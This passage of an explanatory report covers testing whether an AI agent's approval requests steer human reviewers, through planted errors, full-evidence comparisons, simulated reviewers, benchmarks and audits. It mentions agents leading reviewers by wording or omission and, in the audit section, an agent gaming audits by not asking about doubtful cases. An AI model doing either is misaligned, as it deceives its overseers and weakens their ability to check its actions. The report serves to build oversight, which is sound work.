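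If a reviewer approves none of four flawed proposals, d′ becomes infinite. The usual fix adds 0.5 to the number approved and 1 to the total, which gives 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. Researchers differ on what to count as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check recommendations, counts rejecting an error as a hit. That leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in that paper means a tendency to reject.

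The test also has to last long enough to show whether a reviewer's answers change over time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence to say yes in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. People who got no recommendation didn't change. Part of the drop may have happened because feedback stopped after the first ten puzzles. Even so, a company that tests only a reviewer's first few requests could miss a similar drop.

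### How many errors, and whether reviewers expect them

Flawed proposals are usually rare, so waiting for enough of them takes a long time. A company needs about 40 flawed proposals under each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share that reviewers approve. If one live request in 100 is flawed, it needs about 4,000 requests per wording. Detecting a fall from 15% to 10% takes about 680 flawed proposals, or 68,000 live requests, per wording. The company can get enough flawed proposals in an afternoon by planting errors.

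Differences in d′ are harder to establish than differences in c. In the example above, the gap in d′ is 0.41, but with 100 proposals of each kind the margin of error is about 0.64. The gap in c is 0.57, with a margin of 0.32. So the company could be fairly sure that the leading wording made reviewers readier to approve, but not that it made them worse at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. It would need about 490 sound and 490 flawed proposals per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in d′ of this size. Experiments that find a change in bias but none in discrimination may have been too small to detect a change in discrimination.

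These figures apply when each judgment comes from a different person. Someone who misses one planted error is likely to miss others, so ten judgments from one reviewer give less information than one judgment from each of ten reviewers. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a test with ten flawed proposals per reviewer needs nearly three times as many judgments in total.

A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence. Reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors could still be missing almost 10% of errors like them.

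Once reviewers learn that some errors are planted, they will probably look harder than usual. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers limited this problem by showing each person one dangerous command. A company with 20 reviewers would get too little data that way. It can instead plant errors rarely, vary the kind of error, and ask reviewers afterward whether they suspected anything. It could also warn a random half of them beforehand. Comparing the two groups would show how much suspicion improves their checking, and the warned group's results would be roughly the best the company can expect.

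Planted errors test only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. If every flawed merge pairs a father with his son, the result is weak evidence about merges of two unrelated customers who share an office phone.

### Comparing with the full evidence

Comparing reviewers who see only an agent's request with reviewers who see the full records can test the agent as well as help train it. The reviewers with the full records should get one standard question for every case, written before anyone has seen the accounts, so that nobody words it to suit the case.

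The company should compare decisions case by case, because matching totals can hide disagreements. Suppose the group working from the request and the group working from the full evidence each approve 60 of 100 merges. If each group approved 15 merges that the other refused, they disagree on 30 cases. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people, so a third group should also work from the full evidence to measure it. If the two full-evidence groups disagree on 12 cases, the request accounts for roughly the other 18.

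The test can also identify which omission matters. If reviewers approve 87 merges when they see only the request and 60 when they see the full records, the company can add the birth dates to the request and show it to new reviewers. If approvals fall to 62, the missing dates explain nearly all of the gap. If they fall only to 85, most of the gap comes from another omission or from the request's wording.

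This test is the most useful of the four for preferences, because a preference has no right answer for the tester to plant. If 70% of customers choose express shipping when the agent asks, and 45% choose it when they see every option with its price, the agent's question has raised the share by 25 percentage points.

The comparison depends on the quality of the records and of the reviewers, who may start to skim if each case runs to 40 pages. Including some cases with known answers would show whether the reviewers with full evidence decide better. The test also takes a lot of reviewer time. At 15 minutes a case, two groups reviewing the same 100 cases would need 50 hours, even with only one reviewer per case in each group.

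### Can language models play the reviewer?

A simulated reviewer costs almost nothing to run and can answer thousands of requests overnight. It would make all these sample sizes easy to reach if it responds to wording the way people do.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared how nudges affect models and people, using a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the eight models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. When the game offered a default basket, people ended up with it 88% of the time and three of the models always did. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't remove the difference between models and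 people.

"Hypersensitive" describes the models' responses to early suggestions well, but not all their other responses. Two models responded to the default about as much as people did. When a suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time, but two models did so only 13% and 15% of the time. Those models are now old. A test with a simulated reviewer might therefore exaggerate the effect of a mildly leading request or miss the effect of a strongly leading one.

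*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated survey respondents react too strongly to framing. The respondents read news stories that framed crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus in different ways. The framing shifted real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but it shifted the opinions of respondents played by one model by 0.64. A better simulation method only reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48. However, the simulation predicted fairly well which frames would have larger effects. Simulated reviewers might therefore help a company choose which wordings to test on people, even if they can't measure the effect.

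Some of these reactions may be imitations of famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave a model the choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. People tend to prefer the sure outcome when they read about gains. The model showed almost no such effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then the effect was 62 percentage points. A model that learns it is in a study of leading questions might likewise imitate what such studies usually find.

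Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, is another doubtful case. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings and concluded that, in English, they lean toward answering "no" whatever it means. The published counts support a different reading. Each model's shares of yeses to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" add up to between 120% and 130% for four of the models and 98% for GPT-4o. The reversed-wording calculation treats the excess over 100% as acquiescence, which gives 20 to 30 points for the four models and none for GPT-4o. Braun reached the other conclusion by comparing the "no" answers to each wording with those to a neutral question, although "no" means the opposite when the question is "Do you disagree?" On either reading, the models differ too much from one another for any of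 them to stand in for people on this test.

Pochampally found that newer models can also be sensitive to format. Ten models each judged 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including the standard menu of options, the same menu in varying order, a shorter version and an open question. The largest change in how often a model chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the format with the largest effect varied by model. This evidence is indirect because the models were deciding whether an agent should act, not playing a human reviewer. But if a simulated reviewer's answers can shift by 50 points when only the format changes, a tester can't tell whether a shift came from steering or from a quirk of the model.

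Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulators cooperated more and rated the agent more favorably. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to simulate users scored between 47 and 67. A test of steering needs reviewers who sometimes object, and these simulators were weak at that.

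The mismatch may also vary between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that tests a wording on simulated reviewers could therefore conclude that the wording is fair when the test covers only some of its customers. *UserProxyBench* (2026) doesn't measure this mismatch, because it scores whether a simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

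Language models are still useful for scoring text, generating alternative wordings and finding bugs in a test before the company pays participants. But the company needs human participants to learn how often reviewers approve flawed proposals, how much a wording changes that rate, and whether reviewers get careless over an afternoon. It also needs them to check any simulated reviewer it wants to use. If the simulated reviewer's answers have matched people's on 20 wordings, it may be good enough to screen the next 200, but the company should test the winning version on people.

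### What existing benchmarks measure

No published benchmark appears to measure steering in confirmation requests. The closest ones measure whether a model asks at the right time, whether its questions are useful, or whether it manipulates people in conversation.

In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), "steering" means directing an agent rather than influencing a reviewer. A model decides whether the agent should continue, ask for clarification, request approval or pass the matter to someone else, but the benchmark doesn't score the wording of the request for approval.

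Benchmarks for clarifying questions, such as the one in *When and What to Ask*, score the information gained, so they miss leading questions, as the training rewards do. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) found that models often ask which region the user is interested in, although in at least three-quarters of cases the simulated user had no answer to give. This finding helps identify wasted questions but not leading ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests instructions that discourage a model from listing all the possible meanings of a request before it asks. That keeps a conversation short, but a reviewer choosing between alternatives may need to see them all.

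Manipulation benchmarks test for something closer to steering. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in multi-turn conversations, with one language model playing the user and another judging. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep people using a product. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that such benchmarks can't show whether manipulation succeeds, because it succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. The same objection applies to steering. A benchmark could score a request's wording and omissions automatically, but it would need human answers to show that the request changed anyone's decision.

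*DelegationBench* contains some of the material for such a benchmark. Pochampally sorted 227 questions that models asked while working into 120 simple requests for permission and 107 that offered alternatives, asked about timing or combined a request for permission with a request for facts. A plain "yes" led the agent to act after 97.5% of the simple requests but only a third of the timing questions. Researchers could score these questions for leading wording and missing evidence, then show them to people alongside neutral versions.

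### Auditing live requests

Laboratory tests can't cover everything an agent will ask at work, so a company also needs to check real requests. It should log each request exactly as the reviewer saw it, including the order of the options. The log should also record what the agent had read, because otherwise an auditor can't tell what the request left out. It should include any earlier refusals, how long the reviewer took, and what happened if nobody answered.

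The auditor draws a random sample and gives the full records to someone who hasn't seen the request or the reviewer's answer. The sample should include refusals. It should also include actions the agent took without asking, because otherwise an agent could improve its audit results by not asking about doubtful cases.

Live audits are a good way to find new kinds of fault, but they give imprecise estimates of how often rare ones occur. If three of 300 approved merges turn out to be wrong, the true rate of wrong approvals could be from about 0.2% to 3%. Showing that a new wording had cut wrong approvals from 1% to 0.5% would take roughly 4,700 audited approvals for each wording. The company can find more errors by sampling more heavily from risky actions and very fast approvals, but it then has to correct for this when it estimates the overall rate.

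A company can also compare two wordings on live requests by assigning them at random. Both should seem fair, because the approvals will take effect. The company should test a wording it believes is leading only on the copy of the database.

Audits can also show whether planted errors are realistic. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, but an audit that includes refusals suggests they catch only 40% of real ones. Either the planted errors are too easy to catch or reviewers have learned to recognize them. In both cases, the company should replace the planted errors with copies of mistakes the audit found.
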